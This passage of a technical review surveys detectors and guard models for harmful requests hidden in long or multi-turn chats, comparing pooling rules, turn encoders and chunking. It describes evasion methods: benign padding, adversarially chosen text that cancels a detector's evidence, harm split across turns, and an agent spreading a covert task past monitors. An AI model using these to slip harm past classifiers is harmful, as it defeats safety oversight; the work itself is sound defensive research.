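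A shortage of examples is a more likely cause, since the training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. The task is also hard because the benign conversations about security in the test set look similar to the attacks. The attention probe that used the maximum at test time missed 2.7% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged about 70% of these benign conversations, compared with 11.5% for the selected probe.

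The selected probe missed 42.5% of short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, 14 times its miss rate on long attacks. A pooling rule can keep a high token score from being averaged away, but it can't help if no token scores high.

### The pooling rule in other domains

The main results cover only one domain, cyberattacks, and use only code as filler. It isn't clear whether this makes the task easier or harder than detecting harm in long chats. Code is related to hacking, so it should produce more near misses than encyclopedia articles would. But in LongGuard, code filler reduced guard models' recall the least, and conversation reduced it the most. The Gemini study did not test long, real conversations.

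Kramár and colleagues compared the pooling rules on public datasets about ethics, truthfulness and news, using the open model Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The training and test texts came from the same sources. Plain attention pooling had the highest median AUROC, 0.983, and rolling windows had 0.979. The advantage of rolling windows in the Gemini tests therefore seems specific to inputs much longer than those in training.

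On short texts, a probe that reads only the last token can do better than one that takes the mean or maximum over all tokens. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes on texts of at most 512 tokens and found an average AUROC of 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean. The last token can draw on information from the whole text, so the language model has in effect already done the pooling. On very long inputs, however, this approach has the same problem as the guard models, whose verdict also depends on what information reaches the last token.

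Max pooling can also outperform mean pooling on somewhat longer texts when the target isn't harm. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used probes to detect false statements in chatbot answers. With one model, Mistral-Nemo, max pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points when the answer limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. This is consistent with dilution, but the longer answers also came from different prompts and contained a different proportion of errors, so length may not be the reason.

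The strongest criticism of maximum-style rules comes from a paper on chemical and biological weapons, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026). It argues that these rules teach a probe to react to isolated keywords, so that a biologist's harmless question triggers it because the question names a dangerous pathogen. The paper's probe averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest windows. Training also penalises scores that vary a lot between suspicious windows in harmless examples.

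He and colleagues compared this with the Gemini team's rolling attention probe on three open models, using a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. On the chemical weapons tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the rolling attention probe scored 70.1%, the top-eight rule alone 81.0%, and the top-eight rule with the penalty 81.7%. A probe trained with the sliding-window method of Cunningham and colleagues, which gives high-scoring windows more weight without fixing their number, scored 78.9%. The difference between the sliding-window probe and the top-eight rule is small compared with the variation between training runs, but the rolling attention probe scored clearly lower than both.

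Averaging a fixed number of windows doesn't reintroduce dilution. In the earlier example, 35 windows of 16 tokens fit inside the 50-token request, so the eight highest average 10 whether the prompt has 100 tokens or a million. But the rule may require less agreement than He and colleagues suggest. The windows overlap, so any token away from the edges of the text belongs to 16 of them. If one such token has an extremely high score, all eight selected windows can contain it. Averaging within each window gives some protection against this, but requiring eight windows adds little if they can all overlap.

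The weapons conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how the top-eight rule would perform on the Gemini team's long inputs. He and colleagues also report that their probe still performs worse on harmless professional conversations full of technical terms, particularly long ones. A chemist who discusses toxic compounds for hours produces many high-scoring windows, so requiring eight of them won't prevent a false alarm.

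## Harmful turns deliberately surrounded by benign ones

An attacker can surround a harmful request with benign turns in the hope that a classifier will label the conversation safe. In the tests so far, researchers picked the benign filler, mostly at random. Filler chosen to mislead the classifier could work better than random text of the same length, since some text is probably more likely than other text to be labeled safe. But the chatbot still has to detect the request and answer it, which limits how well an attacker can hide it.

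### Two collections of attacks

Chen and colleagues ran six guard models on two collections of long attack prompts, MSJ and NINJA. Both use the same 80 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. In MSJ, the request follows a long series of harmful example dialogues. In NINJA, it appears at the start, middle or end of benign text written by a language model. The table gives each guard's unsafe recall on both collections, in percent. For comparison, it also gives the guard's recall in LongGuard's main test with about as much text as an average NINJA prompt.

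| Guard model | Starting model | MSJ | NINJA | Main test, 4,096 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Llama 3.1 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 25.9 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | Llama 3.1 | 75.6 | 35.2 | 17.1 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | Llama 3.1 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 36.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | Qwen2.5 | 99.7 | 75.7 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | Qwen3 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Qwen3 | 10.6 | 72.7 | 70.1 |
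| Mean | | 73.6 | 65.0 | 52.8 |

On MSJ, average recall fell from 93% at about 4,000 words to 39% at about 64,000. Dilution by benign text cannot have caused this drop, because the text around the request is harmful too and the harmful share stays high at every length.

Part of it comes from YuFeng-XGuard, which scored low mostly because the examples caused it to stray from its required answer format. 88% of its outputs were unparseable, and it labeled only about four of the 320 prompts safe.

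The rest of the drop comes from four of the six guards. Qwen3Guard caught every prompt and PolyGuard missed one, so the other four must have averaged about 9% on the longest prompts to bring the overall average down to 39%. Those four are YuFeng-XGuard and the three guards built on Llama 3.1. In the earlier control with repeated harmful passages, which went up to 32,768 words, the guards' margins had not shrunk systematically. The drop may therefore begin beyond that length, or the strange format of the prompts may cause it.

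NINJA is the better test of dilution because the surrounding text is benign. Its prompts average about 4,600 words, and recall again fell as they got longer. But five of the six guards did better on NINJA than in the main test at 4,096 words, so these results give no evidence that text from a purpose-built attack hides a request better than random encyclopedia pages do. The comparison is loose because the main test also includes toxic remarks and chatbot answers, which may be harder to recognize than HarmBench's requests. Without the guards' recall on the 80 requests alone, we can't tell how much of the 35% average miss rate is due to the benign text.

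Neither collection contains any harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged every long prompt would score 100%. The same problem affects the averages of 100% and 81% from classifying the prompts in chunks.

### When the attacker knows the detector

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tests how benign padding affects a detector for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email for an AI agent that handles someone's inbox. Adding random benign emails did not reduce the detector's recall, and adding the benign emails it rated least risky reduced recall slightly. However, an attacker who knew the detector's learned weights could make it miss attacks by adding a small amount of chosen benign text.

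In that last result, the added text cancels the evidence of an attack, which isn't dilution in the strict sense. The detector is linear, so it adds up a weighted score for each feature of the text, and features with negative weights offset those that indicate an attack. This is an extreme case of filler counting as evidence of safety, which She and colleagues found in a milder form in guard models.

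Guard models are not linear, so finding such text for them would be harder. But the weights of many guard models are free to download, so an attacker can test text on his own copy. Tests with random filler don't measure how well a guard would resist text chosen this way.

### Scoring a few turns or the whole history

Multi-turn attacks written by people usually contain some harmless turns, even when the attacker doesn't deliberately add padding. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested whether a detector does better on such attacks when it scores a few turns at a time or the whole history at once. They used 537 human-written attacks and 2,000 WildChat conversations with a similar distribution of lengths.

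The GradSafe detector uses the chatbot's own model. It adds a compliant reply ("Sure") to the user's text and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Gradients for harmful requests tend to point in a characteristic direction, so GradSafe scores a new text by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

Sheta and colleagues scored every window of one, two, three or more consecutive user turns and took the highest score. They also joined all the user turns and scored them once. When the chatbot used Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.81 for single turns, 0.76 for windows of three turns and 0.74 for the whole history. At a false-positive rate of 10%, recall fell from 51% with single turns to 32% with the whole history.

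The gap was wider in longer conversations, as expected if benign turns dilute the signal. In conversations with seven or more user turns, scoring single turns gave an AUROC of 0.86, while scoring the whole history gave 0.74. This is good evidence for dilution in this detector, although the researchers did not add or remove benign turns around a fixed attack. Taking the highest of many scores also differs from scoring once, so the fairest comparison is among the windows, where the AUROC fell steadily as the window grew from one turn to seven.

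With Qwen2.5-7B as the chatbot's model, the order reversed. The detector did best on the whole history, at 0.59, and reached 0.56 on single turns. Sheta and colleagues conclude that the dilution explanation does not extend to Qwen. But 0.5 is chance, and the confidence intervals of the two results overlap. The detector had found hardly any signal in this model, so benign turns had little to dilute.

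The study also shows how much a result can depend on the benign conversations in the test. The three-turn windows separated the same attacks from 183 benign chats written by a language model with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for real benign chats. A threshold that flagged 9% of the artificial chats flagged 91% of the real ones.

### A detector that encodes each turn separately

Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, published their detector in June 2026. It avoids reading the transcript as one long text, and works in four steps:

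1. A small language model with 278 million parameters, the encoder, reads each turn on its own. It produces a list of numbers for every token, and a summary of the whole turn in the same form.
2. A second network relates the turn summaries to one another through attention. It also has one extra slot that belongs to no turn, which gathers evidence about the conversation as a whole.
3. The same network attends to the individual tokens of the turns, so that it can recover wording that the summaries left out.
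4. After four layers of this, the detector turns the contents of the extra slot into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

In the gardening chat, the encoder would summarize the message about the dog without reading anything about roses. The message's summary would then compete for attention with 23 other summaries instead of thousands of tokens. By the formula for a single attention head, it would need a score advantage of about 3.1 to get half the attention, compared with 5.8 for the message's tokens in the 32,000-token transcript.

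The detector also avoids dilution in a cruder way, by discarding text. It cuts off the end of any turn longer than 256 tokens and keeps only the latest 24 turns, so it reads at most 6,144 tokens. In a live chat, it could still flag a harmful turn while the turn is recent, but if it runs only on the finished transcript, it misses any harmful turn before the last 24.

### The conversations it learned from

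Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. The largest group of jailbreaks, 24,392 conversations, presents harmful requests as something innocent, such as academic research or fiction. Only 903 have a single adversarial turn inserted into an otherwise benign conversation, which is the kind of jailbreak most relevant to dilution.

In this data, a conversation is a jailbreak only if the attacker gets the chatbot to produce harmful content, so the gardening chat, in which the chatbot declined to help, would count as safe. Recall therefore measures something different here than in LongGuard, where the request alone makes an input unsafe.

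The test set has 14,038 other conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks. They average about nine turns and 2,000 tokens, much shorter than the texts on which guard models failed worst. A few safe conversations have up to 102 turns, partly to stop the detector from treating length as a sign of an attack.

### What separate encoding gains

The table shows results for the detector, three reduced versions of it and several language models that classified the same conversations, in percent.

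| Detector | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1 | 2.8 |
| Without attention to individual tokens | 90.8 | 5.1 |
| Without attention between turns | 78.3 | 3.0 |
| Average of the turn summaries | 75.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, two of three checks | 37.0 | 3.2 |

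The full detector is best compared with the version that averages the turn summaries, because both use the same kind of encoder. The averaging version missed 16.5 percentage points more jailbreaks and also raised more false alarms, so a different threshold alone can't explain the gap. Relating the turns to one another accounts for most of the gain in recall, while looking back at individual tokens mainly prevents false alarms.

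Small differences in the table may be noise. When the team varied the number of layers from one to five, recall fluctuated between 89.8% and 92.1%. Attention to tokens adds 1.3 points of recall, which is less than that 2.3-point spread, but it also cuts false positives from 5.1% to 2.8%, a much larger change in false positives than varying the number of layers produced. Even a single layer reached 90.3% recall, so the advantage over averaging doesn't depend on a deep network.

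Hu and colleagues attribute that advantage to dilution, but it can't be the only reason. The 16.5 points correspond to about 970 conversations, and the test set contains only 729 with a single inserted turn. Even if the average had missed all 729 and the full detector had caught them all, that would leave about 240 conversations unexplained. These come from attacks spread over several turns, where a network that relates the turns can recognize a pattern that no single turn shows.

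Averaging is a much milder problem in conversations of about nine turns than in the Gemini team's longest prompts, where a probe that averaged token scores missed 99% of attacks.

### How well it catches a single inserted turn

The test set has 729 conversations with one inserted turn, 461 of them with 9 to 21 turns and 268 with 19 to 31. The detector's overall recall of 92.1% doesn't show how well it did on these conversations. It missed about 465 jailbreaks of all kinds, so it could have missed anywhere from none to 64% of the inserted turns.

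The position of the inserted turn also matters. It comes late in the conversation in the training examples, and in the test examples where the paper specifies its position. Cutting a conversation to its last 24 turns would rarely remove such a turn, and a detector can do well on these examples by learning to examine later turns closely. Neither truncation nor closer attention to later turns helps detect a harmful exchange near the beginning that is followed by weeks of benign conversation.

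The detector's attention shifts towards later turns in jailbreaks. In 1,000 test conversations, the extra slot gave the first three turns about 40% of its attention between turns when the conversation was safe. In jailbreaks, it spread its attention more evenly, and at turn 21 its attention to individual tokens was 16 times as high as in safe conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the detector has learned to detect escalation. But if the jailbreaks in the sample were longer than the safe conversations, more of them would have reached turn 21, and that alone would make the ratio high.

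### How far to trust the comparison with Claude

The small detector beat Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's flagship model at the time of the test, on both recall and false positives. But the comparison favours the detector. Hu and colleagues trained it on nearly 100,000 conversations labelled under their own definition of a jailbreak, and the training and test data share many attack types. They removed test conversations that matched training conversations or had the same opening or ending, but that doesn't remove a shared style. They generated about 55% of the test jailbreaks themselves, including all those with a single inserted turn. The safe test conversations also come largely from the same public collections as those in the training data. The researchers work for a company that sells security products, so they also have a commercial interest in showing that a specialised detector beats a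 general model.

The Llama 3.3 comparison is weak evidence about dilution. In one version, the model received only the last four turns, so it could not catch anything earlier. In another, it checked the whole conversation from three angles and flagged it if at least two checks agreed. Recall and false positives were almost the same in both versions, which suggests that the missing turns were not the main problem. But the prompts also differed, and neither version tested the model on the harmful turn alone.

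The false-positive rate of 2.8% is about seven times the 0.38% that limited the usefulness of Anthropic's earlier system. If one conversation in 10,000 were a jailbreak, the detector would flag about 300 harmless conversations for each jailbreak it caught.

The detector's results show that encoding turns separately can work well on conversations of ordinary length, and the comparison with averaging is reasonably convincing. But the results may not apply to transcripts of 32,000 tokens, because the detector would discard at least 80% of the text.

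### Benign requests between harmful steps

An attacker can also put benign requests between the steps of a harmful project. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this with 582 artificial conversations in which an AI agent carries out a harmful task step by step. They compared these with versions that had benign requests between some of the steps. The classifiers gave a suspicion score as each conversation went on. A classifier got credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

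With Gemma 4 as the monitor's model, the inserted requests changed the share of well-timed flags by between −5 and +3 percentage points, depending on what the monitor read and how it was prompted to judge. The share fell by 3 to 5 points for one monitor that read only the agent's current message, which other turns can't dilute. Changes of this size therefore probably have other causes, such as differences between the two sets of generated conversations.

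The test also diluted the harmful content only mildly. The extra requests lengthened the conversations by at most about half, so the harmful share fell by no more than about a third, compared with a factor of 128 in LongGuard.

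## Harm that shows only across several turns

Suppose two users each ask a chatbot when their neighbours are going on holiday. One has already asked about slug pellets and what the neighbours' dog likes to eat, while the other has mentioned offering to water the neighbours' plants. A classifier that reads only the last question must give both users the same label, so it either misses the user planning to poison the dog or flags the one trying to help. Better training or a different threshold can't fix this, because the classifier needs the earlier turns to distinguish the two users. Methods that split the transcript may also lose the connection between those turns and the last question.

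Reading the earlier turns can also help a classifier avoid flagging harmless conversations. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, built a detector that compares a text with typical harmful and harmless examples. They replayed 896 conversations turn by turn and counted a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged it at any point. The detector missed 6.3% of the attacks and flagged 51.2% of the harmless conversations when it read only the current user turn. With all the user turns so far, it missed 4.2% and flagged 22.0%.

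Most of the gain therefore came from fewer false alarms. But Qiu and Li had set the detector's threshold on complete prompts, and the full history resembles a complete prompt more than a single turn does. The attacks also used word-substitution ciphers, and the low miss rate on single turns suggests that most of the attacks were recognizable without the history.

### Innocent and malicious users with similar questions

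Shen and colleagues built a more demanding test from 400 harmful requests about chemistry and cybersecurity and 400 harmless ones that use similar technical terms. For each request, a program ran up to 20 conversations with a chatbot, requesting the information step by step. In the harmful conversations, a language model judged after each chatbot answer whether the user now had enough information to do harm. The conversation ended at the first turn where the model judged that the user did, and a second model checked that judgment.

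A detector reads each new answer before the user does, and either passes or blocks it. It should block a harmful conversation at exactly the last turn and never block a harmless one. These are the results for several detectors, in percent:

| Detector | What it reads | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked too early | Harmful: blocked at the right turn | Harmless: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
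| Llama Guard 3 | Whole dialogue | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Summary of the dialogue | 99.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | Whole dialogue | 78.8 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | Summary of the dialogue | 81.5 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Whole dialogue | 78.7 | 7.3 | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | User's questions only | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 35.2 |
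| Qwen3-4B | Whole dialogue | 70.8 | 16.8 | 12.4 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | User's questions only | 83.1 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| TurnGate (Qwen3-4B, trained for this task) | Whole dialogue | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 16.6 |

Llama Guard 3 let nearly everything through. GPT-5.2, a far larger model, blocked 21% of the harmful conversations at some point and 17% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them even with the whole dialogue.

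GPT-5.2 caught many more attacks when it read only the user's questions than when it read the whole dialogue, though it also blocked twice as many harmless conversations. The instructions differed too. With the whole dialogue, GPT-5.2 had to say whether the current exchange produced harmful content, while with only the questions it had to judge whether they led to a malicious goal together. Some of the attacks it missed with the whole dialogue may therefore reflect reasonable judgments about the current exchange. For this reason, the result may not contradict Shen and colleagues' argument that a detector needs to see the chatbot's answers, which may be vague and harmless or may supply the missing details.

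The test doesn't measure how much the history helps, because no detector judged the latest turn alone. Some of the harm may be visible without the history. In one published example, the user asks general questions about securing cryptocurrency payments and then asks how to apply the answers to a phishing website. Most people would call that last question harmful on its own, but neither Qwen3Guard nor the GPT-5.2 monitor that read the whole dialogue blocked it. In a harmless example about the sociology of drug trafficking, Qwen3Guard blocked the first turn and the same GPT-5.2 monitor blocked the third.

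Shen and colleagues' own detector, TurnGate, did much better with the same kind of input. They trained Qwen3-4B with a label for every turn, then rewarded it for blocking at the right turn and penalized early blocks, misses and false alarms. TurnGate had a miss rate of 18%, compared with 71% for the untrained model reading the whole dialogue, and it also raised fewer false alarms. The text therefore contained evidence of harm, and a model with 4 billion parameters could learn to use much of it.

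TurnGate's training didn't transfer fully to a new subject. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50% of the harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity. TurnGate also blocked 41% of the harmful conversations too early, before the evidence was complete. Early blocking prevents the harm, but a detector that does it often may be reacting to the subject or style of the questions.

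### Llama Guard with instructions to judge the direction

*TRACE* tests whether it is enough to instruct a guard model, Llama Guard 3, to consider the whole conversation. After each of the chatbot's answers, the guard received the full conversation with instructions to consider how the requests were changing and what they were building toward. It was also instructed to treat a message that looks harmless alone as unsafe if the conversation was steering toward harmful content. A refusal replaced any answer the guard flagged.

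Seven attack programs tried to get the chatbot to help with 120 harmful goals. They succeeded 74.9% of the time on average without a defence, and 55.1% of the time with Llama Guard 3. The guard cut one program's success rate from 80.8% to 25.8%, but another's only from 90.8% to 89.2%. It caused few extra refusals of harmless prompts, lowering the share that the chatbot fully answered from 93.0% to 90.3%.

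Giving Llama Guard 3 the history and the instructions was therefore not enough to stop every attack. The attack success rate isn't the guard's miss rate, though, because most of the attack programs could try several times and needed only one success. The study also didn't test Llama Guard 3 on the latest message alone, so we don't know how much the history and the instructions helped.

The paper's own defence, also called TRACE, reduced the average success rate to 14.5%. It is a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B, the same starting model as Llama Guard 3. Before each answer, it writes an assessment that lists signs of manipulation and the turns where they appear, gives the case for an innocent and a malicious reading of the conversation, and scores both. It then decides whether to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline.

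TRACE's lead over Llama Guard 3 is much larger on attacks from the programs that also supplied its training conversations. Attacks from those five programs succeeded 12.5% of the time against TRACE and 64.7% of the time against Llama Guard 3. For the other two programs, the rates were 19.6% and 31.2%. TRACE fully answered 93.3% of the harmless prompts, but those were single messages. Shen and colleagues' harmless conversations, which gradually go deeper into a dangerous subject, would be a harder test of whether it raises false alarms.

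### Missing the harm without dilution

Dilution probably explains little of these failures, because the programs made nearly every turn serve the harmful goal. A classifier can give all the relevant turns plenty of attention and still fail to combine them.

In the slug-pellet conversation, suppose poisoners are five times as likely as other users to ask each of the three questions, about the pellets, what the dog eats, and the holiday. If the questions are independent pieces of evidence, poisoners are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as likely as other users to ask all three. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Each question contributes ln 5, or about 1.6, and the total is about 4.8.

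But an attention head averages the evidence instead of adding it up. If it divides its attention equally between the three questions and ignores the filler about roses, there is no dilution, but the result is still 1.6, the same as for one question alone.

A transformer can get around this. Different heads can pick up different questions, and later layers can add or compare what they found. Adding may not be enough, because the questions are much more suspicious if they concern the same dog and the same week. The model has to learn to combine the questions, however, and training on messages that are harmful by themselves does little to teach this. A detector can also have a part designed to relate the turns, as Hu and colleagues' does.

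Even if a classifier combines the evidence across turns perfectly, that evidence may not justify a flag. If one in 10,000 users who talk about gardening is a poisoner, the three questions raise the probability that a user is a poisoner to only about 1.2%.

*ObjexMT* (2025) offers some evidence that scattered clues are harder to use. It tested how well six language models could name the hidden goal of an attack from the conversation. Accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower with five or six user turns than with one or two, then rose by about 20 points with seven or more. The paper attributes the rise to attackers often restating the goal in the longest conversations. If length were the main problem, accuracy should have kept falling. But the attacks differed between length groups, so the goals in some groups may have been easier to guess.

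Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result for AI agents. In a study by Hills and colleagues (2026), an agent spread a covert task over several proposed code changes. Showing the monitors more of the history wasn't enough to catch the task, but a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

### A test to tell the two failures apart

Researchers could distinguish dilution from a failure to combine by removing the irrelevant turns and classifying the conversation again. If the classifier misses the harm in the full transcript but flags the shortened one, the surrounding turns caused the miss. If it misses both, they did not. A further version, with the user's goal written as one plain request, would show whether the classifier recognizes this kind of harm at all:

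| Version of the conversation | Surrounding turns hide the harm | Failure to combine | Harm not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | safe | safe | safe |
| Relevant turns only | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Goal in one plain request | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe only by chance |

Removing turns also shortens the transcript, so the test would need a length control like LongGuard's, repeating the relevant turns until the transcript is as long as before.

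The removed turns may also contain evidence that a request is harmless. Someone who has talked for an hour about slugs eating his hostas has a good reason to ask about slug pellets, and his questions look more suspicious without that context. Researchers should therefore make the same cuts to harmless conversations with similar questions, so that they can compare recall at the same false-positive rate. They would also need to choose the relevant turns before seeing any verdicts, because almost any question can look like part of a plan in hindsight.

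Shen and colleagues' summaries are a rough version of this test. The summaries removed most of the text but left the two guards' misses almost unchanged, which suggests that the amount of text was not the main problem. However, the small model that wrote the summaries may have left out the details that mattered.

Pramod and colleagues inserted benign requests between harmful steps, which had little effect on their monitors. Even without the insertions, all the monitors were poor at flagging these attacks at the right time. The monitors that judged the agent's actions nevertheless separated harmful from harmless conversations well overall, with an AUROC of 0.95. A monitor can therefore score harmful conversations higher than harmless ones and still fail to flag the point where the steps add up to harm.

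### When a detector only measures length

A detector can also appear to combine evidence across turns when it is really responding to the conversation's length. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show how large this effect can be in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They ran 7,525 multi-turn attacks on four chatbots and tried to predict which would succeed. Their method represents each message as a point and the conversation as a path through those points, then measures features of the path such as its length and direction.

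The classifiers reached a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.991, but they could have used conversation length to tell successful attacks from failed ones. Each attack stopped when it succeeded or after eight turns, so every failed attack ran for eight turns, while successful ones averaged 3.3. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference, because a conversation with more turns also has a longer path.

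Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and how they represented the messages. One classifier still reached 0.61 with only the first two turns, so there was a weak signal that didn't depend on length.

The cut also kept nearly all the failed attacks but only about 640 of some 5,200 successful ones, so the lower figures are based on successes that were unusually slow. The shortened conversations can still reveal the outcome, because an attack that succeeded on the sixth turn still includes the harmful answer and no failed attack has one.

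Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 on the six-turn conversations and 0.49 on their first four turns, which is no better than chance. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so these scores measure how well a detector predicts which attacks will succeed, not whether it can tell attackers from innocent users.

Length can also distort tests of dilution. If the harmless conversations in a classifier's training data are usually longer than the harmful ones, the classifier may learn to treat length as a sign of safety. It would then miss more harm as researchers add filler, even if the filler took no attention away from the harmful turns. A classifier could learn a similar shortcut from Shen and colleagues' data, because the harmful conversations stop as soon as the user has enough information, while the harmless ones continue until the chatbot has fully answered the original question. Training a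 classifier on the number of turns alone would show how much of a detector's score such a shortcut could explain.

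## Splitting the transcript and sharpening attention

If a guard model catches a harmful message in a short text but misses it in a long one, developers can split the long text into shorter ones, or leave it whole and change how the guard distributes its attention. Neither remedy requires retraining. Chen and colleagues tried both on the six guards whose attention they had analysed.

### Classifying the transcript in chunks

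Their chunked detection has four steps:

1. Choose a chunk length of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words.
2. Cut the text into consecutive chunks of that length, without overlap.
3. Run the guard on each chunk separately.
4. Label the whole text unsafe if the guard labels any chunk unsafe.

A gardening chat of 32,000 tokens has about 24,000 words, which makes 94 chunks of 256 words. The harmful message about the dog has about 75 words, so it makes up 0.3% of the whole chat but 29% of a chunk that contains all of it. Shorter chunks raise this share further but are more likely to split the message, and a 64-word chunk can't hold all of it.

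Step 4 amounts to taking the maximum over chunks, so harmless chunks can't outweigh one that the guard flags.

### Sharpening selected heads

The second method changes the softmax inside the guard. It divides every attention score by a number τ, called the temperature, before taking the exponential, so that the weight of token i becomes

exp(eᵢ/τ) / (exp(e₁/τ) + exp(e₂/τ) + … + exp(e_L/τ)).

A temperature below 1 widens the differences between scores. In the earlier example, harmful tokens with a score advantage of 3 received 6% of a head's attention in a transcript of 32,000 tokens. Setting the temperature to τ = 0.5 doubles their advantage to 6 and raises their share of attention to 56%.

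When Chen and colleagues multiplied the attention on the harmful passage directly, they had to know where the passage was. Sharpening doesn't require this, because it increases attention to whatever a head already scores highest. They sharpened only the heads that had most consistently singled out harmful passages, using the top 1%, 5% or 10% of all heads and temperatures from 0.1 to 0.7.

But sharpening can shift attention away from the harmful passage if a harmless word scores higher than the passage's tokens. Suppose a word about roses scores 4 and each of the 100 harmful tokens scores 3. At the normal temperature, the whole passage gets about 37 times as much attention as that word. At τ = 0.1, the word gets about 220 times as much attention as the whole passage.

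### How much each method recovers

These are the six guards' average F1 scores for unsafe texts on the main test, in percent.

| Setting | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged guard | 82.7 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 40.2 |
| Chunks of 64 words | 81.5 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Chunks of 256 words | 81.7 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| Sharpening, 10% of heads, τ = 0.5 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 56.2 |
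| Sharpening, 10% of heads, τ = 0.1 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 65.8 | 60.5 | 48.6 |

Chunking makes the score almost independent of length. A 256-word text is a single 256-word chunk, so the first and third rows should have the same score in the first column. They differ by a point, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table mean little.

Sharpening recovered less than half as much as chunking at the longest length. This fits the earlier finding that weak attention to the passage is one cause of the misses but probably not the main one. The lower temperature did worse at every length, and on the shortest texts it did worse than no sharpening.

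The best setting varies with length, so the team added a routing table. For each guard and method, the table has 16 cells, one for each combination of the eight lengths and two kinds of text (prompts and responses). Each cell holds either the setting with the highest F1 on 70% of the harmful and harmless passages or an instruction to leave the guard unchanged. The team kept the other 30% of the passages for testing.

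In use, the guard first classifies the whole text. If the result is "unsafe", it is final. Otherwise, the system looks up the cell for the text's length and kind, and either keeps the result or replaces it with the one from chunking or sharpening.

The team tested the complete procedure on five sets of texts: the main test, the two attack collections (MSJ and NINJA), and two sets of chatbot responses padded with Wikipedia text to as many as 16,000 words. The gains in the table are averages over all five sets, using recall for the attack collections and F1 for the rest.

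| Guard model | Main test F1, unchanged | With chunking | With sharpening | Average gain, chunking | Average gain, sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 50.0 | 77.4 | 63.5 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 48.4 | 79.6 | 75.0 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 53.8 | 82.8 | 75.6 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 80.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 80.3 | 85.2 | 83.3 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
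| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 75.9 | 84.4 | 79.0 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Mean | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 | +21.8 | +12.6 |

The gains, which averaged 21.8 and 12.6 points, went mainly to the weaker guards. The three guards built on Llama 3.1 gained the most, while PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which started with the highest F1, gained almost nothing. PolyGuard still missed half of the unsafe inputs at 32,768 words, so its recall had room to improve, but it also flags many harmless texts, and chunking gives it more chances to do so. Chunking did not change Qwen3Guard's scores on the padded responses, presumably because its routing table did not apply chunking to responses.

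YuFeng-XGuard's gain of 22.7 points is also misleading. Nearly four fifths of it comes from MSJ, where most of the unchanged guard's outputs were unparseable. On the other four sets, the average gain from chunking was 6.0 points.

A single fixed chunking setting would do almost as well as the routing table. Averaged over the five sets, the six guards scored 61.8 unchanged, 82.2 with the fixed setting and 83.6 with the full procedure.

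Chunking and sharpening also helped when the filler was real chats, the closest of these tests to an actual transcript. The average F1 rose from 47.0 to 71.0 with chunking and to 59.0 with sharpening.

### False alarms

False positives lower F1 only slightly on these tests because 58% of the texts in the main test are unsafe. Chunking raised the false-positive rate on that test from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening raised it to 21.9%. The published precision and F1 imply that recall rose from roughly 53% to 84% with chunking and to 71% with sharpening.

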